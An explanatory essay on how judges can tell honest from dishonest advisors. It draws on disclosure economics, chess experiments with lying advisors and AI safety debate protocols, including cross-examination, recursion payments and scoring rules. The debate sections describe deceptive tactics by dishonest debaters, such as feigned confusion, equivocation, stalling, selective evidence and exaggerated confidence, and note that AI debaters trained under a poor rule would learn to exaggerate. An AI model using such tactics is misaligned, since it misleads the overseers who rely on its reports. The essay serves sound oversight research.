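He imagines a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds anything from 0 to 100, and they know that the seller has counted. He can't lie about the number, since the buyers will count the apples later and hold him to it, but he can be vague or say nothing. The argument is easiest to follow in rounds, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely:

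1. Suppose buyers pay for a box with no stated number as if it held the average, 50 apples. A seller with more than 50 would then earn more by stating the number, so he does.
2. The boxes without a number now hold 50 at most, and 25 on average. Buyers notice and pay for 25.
3. Sellers with more than 25 now speak up as well, and the average among the silent drops to about 12.
4. This goes on until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain by speaking. Buyers take silence to mean that there are no apples.

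Buyers also interpret vague claims against the seller. If a seller announces that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal data about his product but not misreport it. The buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with what the salesman has shown him, so the salesman does best to show everything.

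Grossman mentions several facts that a doctor could disclose in this way, including his medical school, his class rank and the number of malpractice suits against him. If the surgeon answers the patient's questions about his school and rank but changes the subject when she asks about the lawsuits, she should expect the number to be large. She can conclude this without any experience of surgeons, as long as she knows that he has the figure and could easily prove it.

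When those conditions fail, silence is weaker evidence against an advisor. Some facts take too long to explain. A doctor may have done important work on ulcers, but a patient might need four years of medical school to understand it. He could quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can verify that because nobody knows what "best" means. Like the doctor's work, much of what advisors argue about in a technical dispute can be checked in principle, but not by the judge in the time she has.

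The judge may also not know whether the advisor has the information, and so may be unable to tell an honest advisor who has no evidence from a liar who is hiding some. If half of all apple sellers have never counted their apples, and buyers can't tell which half, buyers will value a box without a number at about 41 apples instead of none. Sellers who know they have fewer than 41 stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who never counted. Buyers therefore undervalue the uncounted boxes, which hold 50 apples on average. Milgrom's result likewise requires that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding information.

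Even when everything is checkable, the judge may have time to check only a little of it. Milgrom analysed a salesman who has many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few, and found that the salesman presents the most favourable ones. If there are twenty studies of the knee operation and the patient can read three, the surgeon gives her the three most favourable. She can infer that the other seventeen are no more favourable than the weakest of those three, but she can't tell whether they are only slightly worse or disastrous.

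A rival advisor can help bring out the facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties reveals all the relevant facts when those facts are verifiable. A judge may not need a rival advisor if she knows the parties' interests, knows what there is to ask about and reasons as Grossman's buyers do, since she can already infer enough from one advisor's silence. If she lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate this as the condition that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. The patient need not interpret the surgeon's silence if the second doctor will gladly show her the surgeon's malpractice record. But if both doctors work for the same hospital, both may keep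 quiet about what the hospital would like to hide.

In most real disputes, advisors can lie, but lying does them some harm. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) models two fully informed advisors with opposed interests who can both lie, where bigger lies do the liar more harm. If lying were harmless to them, the judge would learn nothing from them, and if it were impossible, she would learn everything. Between these extremes, each advisor sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates in his own favour, and the judge learns the truth only some of the time. The model also has solutions in which she always chooses correctly, but they require her to hold odd beliefs, such as that an advisor who does something unexpected has harmed himself on purpose.

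When the two advisors in Vaccari's model are evenly matched and recommend different things, the judge does best to follow the one who makes the more extreme claim. The rule works in the model because advisors face a larger penalty the further a claim is from the truth, so the advisor whom the facts favour can go further. If exaggeration carried no penalty, the rule would simply encourage it. In Michael and colleagues' debates, verified quotations let judges check some claims but not others.

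### How distrust sustains itself

A signal also works only if the judge responds to it. Suppose judges come to believe that requests for a pause are a trick and start to ignore them. Asking still takes an honest advisor some time and perhaps loses him some goodwill, but it now gains him nothing, so he stops, and liars stop too. Before the change, 60 percent of honest advisors and 30 percent of liars asked, and an advisor who didn't ask was honest with a probability of 22 percent. If the rates fall to 10 and 5 percent, that probability rises to 32 percent, almost the same as before the judge observed anything. If nobody asks, it returns to the judge's starting estimate of 33 percent.

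An onlooker who remembers the old pattern may mistakenly hold an advisor's silence against him, though honest advisors are now as silent as liars. Judges may also mistakenly think they were right to ignore requests, because hardly anyone makes one and they see no evidence to the contrary.

Spence describes beliefs of this kind as self-confirming. Suppose that half the applicants in his example are productive, and that employers will treat an applicant as certainly productive only if he has 1.2 units of education. Everyone else gets the average wage of 1.5. Meeting the requirement would raise a productive worker's wage by 0.5 but cost him 0.6, so he doesn't do it. Employers therefore never see an educated applicant and never learn whether their requirement was sensible. Spence also shows that two groups of equally able workers can settle into different patterns, one with an informative signal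 and one without. He calls the worse-off group's position a "lower level equilibrium trap", meaning a bad situation that persists for reasons internal to the market. Honest advisors could be in a similar position if they are of a kind that judges have learned to dismiss.

With pure cheap talk, there is always an outcome in which the judge ignores everything, the advisor says nothing worth hearing, and neither can improve matters alone. *Meaningful talk* (Streb and Torrens, 2010) argues that such outcomes are more fragile if words have an agreed meaning that people care about. In its model of a buyer and a seller arranging to meet, talk becomes useless only if expectations are completely pessimistic. Costly signals are harder to revive once judges ignore them, because someone has to bear the cost of sending one first, and judges may still ignore it.

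Checkable evidence should be the easiest sign of honesty to make useful again after a judge has stopped listening. In one solution to Milgrom's sales game, the buyer decides to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets this solution aside as unreasonable, because a buyer who actually received a precise and truthful report would be foolish not to use it. An advisor who produces such evidence can therefore get the judge to listen without first being trusted. But this assumes that the judge stops to look at the evidence, and Max took the rook without doing so.

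## Clarifying rules and terms, and asking for a pause

Max misread his advisors' chess notation at least twice in the second game, and nobody stopped play to teach it to him properly. Zane's report said that the confusion and the short time limit made the result harder to interpret. A reader objected that both were part of what the experiment was supposed to measure. A person who relies on AI advisors will also be confused and short of time, and the advisors' job is to foresee such mistakes and prevent them.

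Another reader thought notation was different. In almost any chess position most legal moves are terrible, so a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation will lose even if all his advisors are honest. He compared this to giving a hard programming task and an AI advisor to his grandmother, who has never written code. The first reader accepted the comparison, since people today may understand the skills needed to make a superintelligent AI safe about as poorly as the grandmother understands programming. Zane sided with the second reader, because he expected people in the real situation to be confused about how to reach their goal but not about what the goal is.

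A game with three honest advisors would show how much trouble with notation hurts a beginner when no one is lying, but nobody ran one. The notation slips didn't directly decide this game, since Max still had a winning position on move 22 and lost it with a capture he intended. They may have hurt him indirectly, because an advisor needs notation to explain what happens after a move.

The first reader also pointed out that three honest advisors would probably have asked Max to spend a few minutes on notation after the first mix-up. When some advisors are liars, an honest one may not ask because he expects the judge to disbelieve him, or the judge may refuse because she suspects a trick. Either way, the presence of liars does harm even if they say nothing false. Conor, the honest advisor, did explain some notation, and nobody reported that he wanted a longer pause but didn't ask for it. There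 was time for one, since the game ended with most of an hour unused.

### What a pause does to the judge's time

A judge can consider a request for a pause without deciding whether the advisor who makes it is honest. She can ask whether the pause would leave her better able to check what the advisors tell her. Suppose she has $T$ minutes left and needs $c$ minutes to check one disputed claim. A lesson takes $t$ minutes and reduces the time per check to $c'$. She can check $T/c$ claims without the lesson and $(T-t)/c'$ with it, so the lesson is worth having if

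$$t < T\left(1 - \frac{c'}{c}\right).$$

If a judge has an hour left and each check takes six minutes, she can check ten claims. If a ten-minute lesson cuts each check to four minutes, she can check twelve. With only fifteen minutes left, the same lesson would reduce the number from two to one. An honest advisor who wants to explain something should therefore ask for a pause early.

If she learns nothing from a pause, $c'$ equals $c$, the right-hand side is zero, and she should refuse a pause of any length. Such a pause helps a liar because it uses up time she could have spent checking. A liar who asks for a pause in which she learns something useful makes it easier for her to catch him. The formula doesn't include the advisor's honesty, so she can often grant a useful request from someone she doesn't believe.

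A liar can abuse this. If he gives the lesson himself, he can teach it wrongly, though that risk is small with chess notation, which Max could have looked up in any beginner's book. The judge also has to estimate how much the lesson will help, and whoever proposes it will say it will help a lot. Max could have guessed that ten minutes on notation would be useful, but the patient with the torn cartilage has no idea how much half an hour on reading knee scans would help her.

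Even a good lesson can address the wrong question. The surgeon could explain the scan truthfully and well, and the patient might go home able to recognise a tear without having asked whether the operation works better than exercise. Holland and colleagues make the general point that an advisor can still choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The patient should judge a lesson's worth only by the claims that bear on her decision.

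An advisor's resistance to a pause can be more informative than a request for one. In its advice on scams, the US Federal Trade Commission tells consumers that "Honest businesses will give you time to make a decision." It also tells them to look up a company's phone number themselves and to talk to someone they trust. A pause hurts a scammer because the customer can use it to make checks that the scammer doesn't control. The advice is less reliable when there is a real deadline. A surgeon who presses for an operation this month may sincerely believe that waiting would damage a patient's knee.

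Tournament chess has a rule for pauses that doesn't depend on trusting the player. Under *Article 6* of the laws of chess issued by FIDE, the international chess federation, a player may pause the clock only to get help from the arbiter, the official in charge. The rule gives the example of a pawn that has reached the far side of the board when the piece it should become is not available. The arbiter decides whether the reason was valid, penalises the player if it wasn't, and decides when play resumes.

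An arbiter writing in ECU Magazine (2024) describes a player who had two or three seconds left when her rook flew out of her hand to the side of the board. She paused the clock. When the arbiter asked why, she said she hadn't known how much time she had, but when questioned further she more or less admitted that she wanted time to put the rook on its square. The arbiter ruled that this was not a valid reason. The arbiter could judge the purpose of the pause because the rules of chess are clear and the rook was in plain view. When an advisor asks what a technical term means, a judge who doesn't know the subject will find it harder to tell a valid reason from a pretext.

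### Feigned confusion and ambiguous words

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI ran between people in 2019 to learn how a judge could get correct answers from experts who know more than she does. An honest debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and a dishonest debater defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early debates, which had few rules, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question did not reliably pick the right answer.

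In one of these debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater, who didn't want to answer, asked what "the density varying" meant, suggested one possible meaning, and added a question of his own. According to Barnes and colleagues, he was pretending not to understand "in order to play for time", and hoped to gain control of the discussion with his own question.

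An honest debater who was confused could have written the same reply, so the judge learns little from the request for clarification. She might learn more from whether the debater answers once his opponent has explained the term. But judges in these debates struggled to track which questions each side had dealt with. The team gives examples of such tactics but does not count them or report how often the liars won, so it is unclear how common or effective feigned confusion was.

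The team responded by giving the debates more structure. Each debater supported his position with two to four short claims, his opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with a single objection. This continued until the debaters were arguing about something narrow enough for the judge to decide. Debaters now found it harder to ignore a question, but ambiguity became a bigger problem because they often needed more than the 250 characters allowed per argument to say exactly what they meant.

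An iceberg with an air bubble in it floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. But a floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so losing it makes practically no difference to the displacement.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams. It displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water both before and after the air escapes. If 100 cubic centimetres of the bubble are below the waterline at first, ice fills only 800 of the 900. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, ice fills all 900.

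| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 800 cm³ | 900 cm³ | True | Does not follow |
| The ice and the air in it | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | False | Would follow |

The argument fails under either meaning, but the dishonest debater can switch between them. If his opponent denies that the displacement increases, he says he meant the ice alone. If his opponent denies that the water will spill, he says he meant the whole iceberg. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but this takes up much of his space, is hard for the judge to follow, and didn't work reliably in practice. The judge can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

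The surgeon could do the same with the word "works". If he means that most patients feel better after the operation, he may be right, but they might also have felt better if they had exercised instead. If he means that the operation helps more than exercise, that would be a reason to have it, but the other doctor says that claim is false. The patient should ask him which he means before she tells him what the other doctor said.

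### Cross-examining an earlier copy

A reader of Barnes and colleagues' report compared this kind of evasion to a guessing game in which one player thinks of a word and secretly changes it whenever the other gets close. Asking the first player for the word late in the game doesn't help, because he can choose one that fits all his earlier answers. The guesser needs to know what the word was at the start.

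In *cross-examination*, as Barnes and colleagues use the term, a debater may question a copy of his opponent from just after the opponent made a statement. The copy has not seen the later argument, so it can't adjust its answer to fit that argument. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only what a debater quotes from it.

In the iceberg dispute, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air below the waterline. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says the air is included, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copy keeps evading, he can rephrase the question and then show the judge the evasions. The team hoped this would be enough to discredit an evasive debater, but had not shown that it would be.

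The team's other example is the number of primes up to 20, which is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

1. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine. To reach that total, he says that there are five up to 10 and four above it.
2. The honest debater accepts the four but objects to the five, because there are only four primes up to 10. The next round is about that number.
3. The dishonest debater now splits the five into three primes up to 5, which is correct, and two "between 5 and 10".
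4. The honest debater asks a copy of him to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that it means above 5 and up to 10.
5. The honest debater objects that this range contains only one prime. The judge can test 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 herself and finds that only 7 is prime.

The copy could have said that the range includes 5. The range would then contain two primes, but the dishonest debater would have counted 5 twice, so the honest debater would have objected to the addition instead. The question helps because the copy has to choose a meaning before the honest debater chooses his objection.

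In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE (problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory) to NEXP (problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check).

A debater is easy to copy if it is a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests running several copies of the model, or questioning a single model after removing the debate's previous messages from its input. It also describes a simple form of debate with cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

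Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge needs to read. If the computation consists of $s$ simple logical steps, she needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. For about a million steps that comes to 23 bits. Twenty of them tell her which step the objector disputes. The other three are the result that the first debater gave for that step and the two inputs to it. If the result doesn't follow from the inputs, the objector wins, and if it does follow, the objector loses.

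The judge can let the objector interrupt without trusting either debater, because the interruption takes her almost no time and the objector loses the debate if the objection is groundless. Pointing out the undefended queen to Max would have been such an interruption.

The calculation assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the step she checks, which is more realistic for logic than for most human disputes. *Doubly-Efficient Debate* also has a version for questions of judgement. In its example, one AI debater reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. It must also estimate how likely a person is to see the flaw, say 75 percent. If the other debater stops the review there, human raters look at the study. If close to 75 percent of them see the flaw, the first debater wins; otherwise the objector does.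 This tests only whether the estimate matches human opinion, so a mistake that most raters share would go unnoticed.

The objector also has to know which step is wrong. If it knows only that a long argument contains a mistake, it may not be able to point to anything useful.

### How a liar might use cross-examination

A dishonest debater can also be the one asking the questions. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debater can put the same question to copies of his opponent perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Suppose an honest debater words an answer badly one time in twenty. The chance of at least one bad answer in ten is then

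$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

A judge who sees only that answer may think she has caught a liar. She should ask to see all ten, since one odd answer among ten is weaker evidence of lying than an even split. Another reader worried about questions so obscure and irrelevant to the dispute that two copies of an honest debater might well answer them differently. An inconsistency is therefore better evidence against a debater if his argument depends on the disputed term.

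A dishonest debater under cross-examination may try to avoid definite answers. If asked whether he agrees with a claim, he might reply that it is badly framed and neither true nor false. The team answers that he then can't use the claim later, because his opponent can quote the reply. They still thought that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method, and that cross-examination might give liars new ways to delay a debate or force a draw.

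Barnes and colleagues were also unsure what training on such a game would do to an AI system. Under cross-examination, a debater benefits when its copies all give the same answer and its opponent can't predict it. But the opponent is also a copy, so it can predict whatever the debater's other copies can. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on one. They suspected that the game has no stable solution. They reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no success rates.

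### When nobody can copy the advisors

People can't produce an earlier copy of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues looked for rules that would have a similar effect. They called one good-faith backtracking. If a debater asks what an earlier statement meant and gets an answer he didn't expect, both debaters return to the round in which the statement appeared. The opponent commits to a meaning, and they replay the debate from there. The questioner can then choose his objections knowing what the opponent meant.

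This assumes that neither debater wants to stall. One who expects to lose can keep claiming surprise and going back, so the debate never ends. The team accepted this because it wanted to have people imitate what AI debaters could do with real copies. A judge facing real liars would have to limit how many times each debater may go back. She might also decline to go back when she can see for herself that the original statement was clear.

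Another idea was to have debaters work in pairs and keep one member of each pair out of the room. In the first version, a debater who suspects that his opponent has changed the meaning of a word can issue a challenge. The opponent's partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and says what the word meant. The challenger's partner then sees this answer and the opponent's, and his team wins if he correctly guesses which is which. This is meant to expose an opponent who has adjusted his answer to suit the later argument.

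The researchers had not tried this when they published the rules, and a reader soon found a serious flaw. A partner who guesses blindly is right half the time, so any team that thinks its chance of winning is below 50 percent should issue a challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. The liar would then win many debates he was about to lose. The reader concluded that the rules must give a team almost no chance of winning with a groundless challenge.

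In a later version, the absent partner answers the questions without having seen anything after the original statement. This gives debaters a reason to leave their partners clear notes about what they mean. An honest pair can do this by writing down the truth, but a dishonest pair must either agree in advance on a meaning, which the other side can attack, or give vague answers and hope the judge doesn't mind. This version assumes that the partner can't find out how the debate has gone. It also assumes that he knows the subject well enough to answer as the debater would have, since otherwise an honest pair may contradict itself by accident.

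Some disputes come from the wording of the original question rather than the debaters' statements. In its 2020 debates, the team gave these to a *question-definer*, a neutral person who answers questions about what the puzzle means. The question-definer doesn't see the debate, so he can't tell which side an answer will help. He knows about as much physics as the judge. He may read other puzzles from the same book to learn what simplifications they usually make, but he doesn't see the answer to the puzzle being debated.

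A liar gains very little by feigning confusion about the question if a neutral person answers him quickly, because his opponent doesn't have to use space explaining it. Both sides must accept that person as neutral, and he must be able to settle the question's meaning without taking a side. The neutral person can't say what a debater meant by "the iceberg" in his own argument. Zane had a similar role in the second chess game, and Max could have asked him for a longer lesson without wondering whether he was one of the liars.

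### Paying to choose the next topic

Debates that narrow down to one point need a rule for choosing the point. The team considered picking a debater at random each round and letting him choose, but a liar could then return to the same question whenever he was picked, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. The team instead used a *recursion payment*, a small part of a debater's score that he gives up for the right to choose what they argue about next. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give it up. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, he chooses the next point, and if both are, one of them is picked at random to choose.

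Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the payment is 0.05 points. An honest debater who could raise his chance of winning from 40 to 90 percent by taking the judge to the faulty step would gain half a point on average, so he pays. A liar who only wants to repeat a question the judge has already understood gains nothing, so he doesn't pay. But a liar who could raise his chance from 10 to 30 percent by moving to a more confusing topic would gain 0.2 points on average, so he pays. The payment discourages delay that doesn't affect the verdict, but it doesn't stop a liar from paying to mislead the judge.

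Asking for a pause may also help when a debater holds back an argument until his opponent can no longer reply. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes experiments in which AI critics saved their most valuable criticism for the final turn. The post recommends borrowing from American policy debate, a school and college competition in which three minutes of cross-examination follow each opening speech and the last four speeches may not contain new arguments. In a comment on the post, a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate recommended recursion payments instead, which would let a debater who faces a bad argument at the last moment give up a little of his score for another round to explain what is wrong with it.

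A payment like this deters someone only if it exceeds what he would gain by winning. Developers can arrange this for an AI debater during training, because they decide how its score is calculated. The patient can't control what the surgeon stands to gain. If an implant maker were paying the surgeon thousands for the operation, a small charge for each further discussion would hardly discourage him.

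## Conceding a point and admitting uncertainty

The surgeon who recommends a knee operation concedes a point if he admits that many patients recover without one, as the other doctor said, but still recommends it. If he says he is 70 percent sure that the operation will help, he is stating a probability. If he tells the patient to leave the knee alone after all, he is withdrawing his advice. All three seem to hurt his case, so the patient may take any of them as a sign of honesty. A liar can also do all three, but some would hurt his case much more than others.

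### Withdrawing advice

In the original debate game, a debater that withdraws its answer loses. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. If the first then says "Wait, no...Hawaii!", it should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. They accept that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind the end of training, when both debaters should already be using their best arguments. That reasoning doesn't apply to a doctor who looks at the scan again and notices something new, and a rule that punished him for saying so would harm his patient.

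The rule does stop a liar from changing his story to suit the argument. Irving and colleagues tested this with two AI debaters that could see a handwritten digit and an AI judge, an image classifier, that saw only the pixels they revealed. The debaters took turns revealing six pixels in all. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the games when its opponent had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, but only 74.4 percent when its opponent could win by getting the judge to settle on any wrong digit. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 59.7 percent. Some of the gap may be because the judge chose between two digits in the stricter version and among all ten in the other.

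Adam, who stuck to his bad king move in the first chess game, later explained that an honest advisor in his place would have known the other two were liars and would have given little weight to the opinion of a much weaker player. Such an advisor would have changed his mind only if someone had shown him exactly how the move failed, and nobody did.

Whether a withdrawal is evidence of honesty therefore depends on what prompted it. An advisor who withdraws a claim in response to a specific refutation is doing what an honest advisor would do. An advisor who withdraws it because two known liars disagree with him looks suspicious. A doctor may reasonably change his mind on hearing that a colleague he respects disagrees, even without a specific refutation. A patient whose doctor changes his advice should ask him why.

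A reader of the chess report suggested a middle course. The advisor says he still thinks his move is best, but if the judge won't play it, another specific move would be acceptable. This lets an honest advisor stay useful without pretending to be convinced. Adam could have used the same words to drop the king move, so the judge learns little about the advisor from them. But she does get another move to compare, and Alex was good at comparing moves.

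A confession like the one Adam finally made removes one suspect, but it also helps any other liar. If a judge suspects three advisors equally and knows that two are lying, each has a one in three chance of being honest. Once one confesses, the chance rises to one in two for each of the others. A liar might therefore confess to help an accomplice.

### A scoring rule that punishes candour

Suppose two advisors each estimate the probability that a claim is true. The honest one knows that 98 percent of such claims are true, so he says 98 percent. The dishonest one says 99.99 percent. The judge later learns the truth and rewards whoever assigned the higher probability to the correct answer. The dishonest advisor therefore wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98 percent of the time. An AI debater trained under this rule would learn to exaggerate.

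The rule goes wrong because it depends only on which advisor was closer to the truth, not on how much closer. A logarithmic score, like the one Michael and colleagues used for their judges, fixes this by giving each advisor the natural logarithm of the probability he assigned to what happened.

| | Honest advisor (98%) | Dishonest advisor (99.99%) | Honest advisor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true (98% of cases) | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
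| Claim false (2% of cases) | −3.91 | −9.21 | +5.30 |

The honest advisor still falls slightly behind whenever the claim is true, but he gains far more when it is false. On average his lead is

$$0.98 \times (-0.0201) + 0.02 \times 5.30 \approx 0.086.$$

The same holds for any other exaggeration, and for understatement too. If the true chance is $p$ and an advisor says $q$, his average score is

$$p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

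This rises as $q$ moves toward $p$ from either side and is highest when $q$ equals $p$, so he does best by saying what he believes.

The repair works only on average, and only if the judge finds out the truth. The dishonest advisor stays ahead until one of the claims turns out false. The judge needs 35 such claims for a better than even chance of seeing that happen, but the patient is deciding about only one knee. If the judge never learns the truth and scores the advisors by what she finally believes, they do best by predicting her belief, which may be wrong.

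### Stating confidence and admitting ignorance

In the original game, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's points, even if it leaves the others unanswered. That would be unfair to a debater whose case rests on several pieces of weak evidence. Suppose the patient thinks the operation is as likely to help as not. The surgeon has four independent findings, each twice as likely if the operation would help as if it would not. Together they raise the odds that it will help to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If one finding proves worthless, the odds are still 8 to 1, or 89 percent. An honest surgeon could admit that the finding is worthless and still recommend the operation.

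For cases like this, Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. The surgeon who says that a finding is only mildly encouraging loses nothing when the other doctor points out that it proves little. Irving and colleagues cautioned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the idea would need experiments before anyone relied on it.

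Sometimes an honest debater has to say that nobody knows the answer. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could plead ignorance on every question and the debates would be useless. Their example is a debate about who wins a game under perfect play. One debater says the game will take too long to settle in a 100-move debate. The two then play it, with this debater trying to delay defeat and the other trying to win quickly. If the game ends within 100 moves, the plea of ignorance was unjustified.

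The patient can sometimes run a similar test. If the second doctor says that nobody knows whether the operation works for people her age, the surgeon can answer by showing her a study of such people. If he can't produce one, the second doctor's claim looks more reasonable. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can see when debaters plead ignorance too often, but may not know when a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent failed to show this.

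### Ceding or challenging an objection

Barnes and colleagues' debate rules make debaters decide explicitly what to concede. When a debater receives an objection, he can cede it or challenge it. If he cedes it, it becomes part of his own argument. If he challenges it, the next round may be about that objection alone, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

Sometimes the debaters concede every objection and the debate ends early. In that case, Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that she would probably have accepted each of those objections if the debaters had argued about it, and that there is no other obvious objection she would have accepted.

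They were fairly sure that these instructions were wrong, and gave an example in which the dishonest debater has a 10 percent chance of winning the debate. He gains from making any objection that he has more than a 10 percent chance of winning. Suppose he makes a bad one that the judge would reject 85 percent of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, the honest debater's chance of winning the debate falls from 90 to 85 percent. If the honest debater concedes it and it does his argument little harm, he might still have an 88 percent chance. So he concedes an objection that the judge would probably have rejected, and she wrongly concludes that it was sound.

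If the judge holds the concession against the debater more heavily, conceding may leave him with less than an 85 percent chance of winning, and he should challenge after all. So what she should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and that depends on what they expect her to infer. Barnes and colleagues had not worked out how to resolve this.

A concession is easier to use when the judge only wants to know which claims she can stop checking. Barnes and colleagues tell her to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so she can believe any claim that both accept. Alex could similarly rely on a move that all three advisors recommended. This fails if the honest debater is mistaken or if both debaters are lying.

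Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which silence can work as a concession. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. Each debater may reveal only one pixel. The honest debater might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If she were lying about a pixel's colour, her opponent could reveal that pixel and win, so by leaving it covered he in effect admits that she is telling the truth about the colour. He can still claim that the spot is a blade of grass. She replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, and he then needs another lie because he can't concede that it is an eye without giving up his case.

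Researchers can also measure whether a set of rules favours honest debaters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) compares the score of an AI system arguing for the true answer with the score of one arguing for a false answer. If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the truthful one leads by $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6$, or about 0.29. If conceding every valid objection lowers the judge's belief in the truthful system to 0.6, while the liar concedes nothing and stays at 0.6, the lead disappears and training would no longer favour honesty.

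### How people treat confident and hesitant witnesses

People do not always hold hesitation against a speaker. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. In one of the two experiments, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. The key witness was either certain or admitted some doubt, and in half the versions also made a mistake, saying that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

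The students found the certain witness more credible than the hesitant one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. The hesitant witness who made the mistake was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as the certain witness who made none. However, with only about a dozen students per version, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from one confident and one hesitant witness. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible.

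*Calibration* is the match between how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that people also cared whether a witness had been justified in believing what he said. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, repeated this work online with 108 people and added a second experiment with 109. Participants read two witnesses' accounts of a car accident. The witnesses disagreed about which car was at fault but named the same passenger, one confidently and the other with doubts. Participants then learned whether the witnesses had named the right passenger, and then how good their evidence had been. At each stage, participants chose which witness to believe.

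| What participants had learned | Chose the confident witness when both were wrong | Chose the confident witness when both were right |
|---|---|---|
| The testimony only | 63% | 65% |
| Whether the witnesses were right | 22% | 74% |
| How good their evidence was | 63% | 49% |

The witnesses who were wrong had a good excuse, since the passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. Camera footage showed that the witnesses who were right had been lucky, because the passenger's back was turned to them the whole time. The confident witness's credibility, rated from 1 to 6, fell from 4.4 to 2.7 when participants learned of his error, and the excuse raised it only to 4.1.

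Hesitating made the witness less convincing at first, but his rating barely fell when he turned out to be wrong, staying close to 4 throughout both experiments. A liar who expects to be exposed can hesitate to get the same protection. He can also invent an excuse like the identical twin. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the excuse and it was true by design, whereas the patient would hear the surgeon's excuse from the surgeon.

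People also seem to acquire the skill of using calibration to judge a speaker. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults marked down poorly calibrated speakers but five- and six-year-olds did not, although the children did consider confidence and accuracy separately.

### When the judge has to pay to check

Participants in these witness experiments were told who had been right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily people could find out in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Participants estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, saw an advisor's estimate, and could then revise their own. The advisor was fictional and claimed to be either about 95 percent or about 30 percent sure. He was either right about all five people or wrong about all five.

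When 184 people learned each correct answer for free, they rated the confident but wrong advisor least credible, at an average of 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the hesitant and wrong one. Among accurate advisors, they rated the confident one slightly higher than the hesitant one, at 4.00 against 3.67. People followed accurate advisors more closely, whether or not those advisors were confident.

The second study had 377 participants. Those who got no feedback moved, on average, 93 percent of the way to a confident advisor's estimate, but only 60 percent of the way to a hesitant one's. Whether the advisor was right made no difference, because these participants could not tell.

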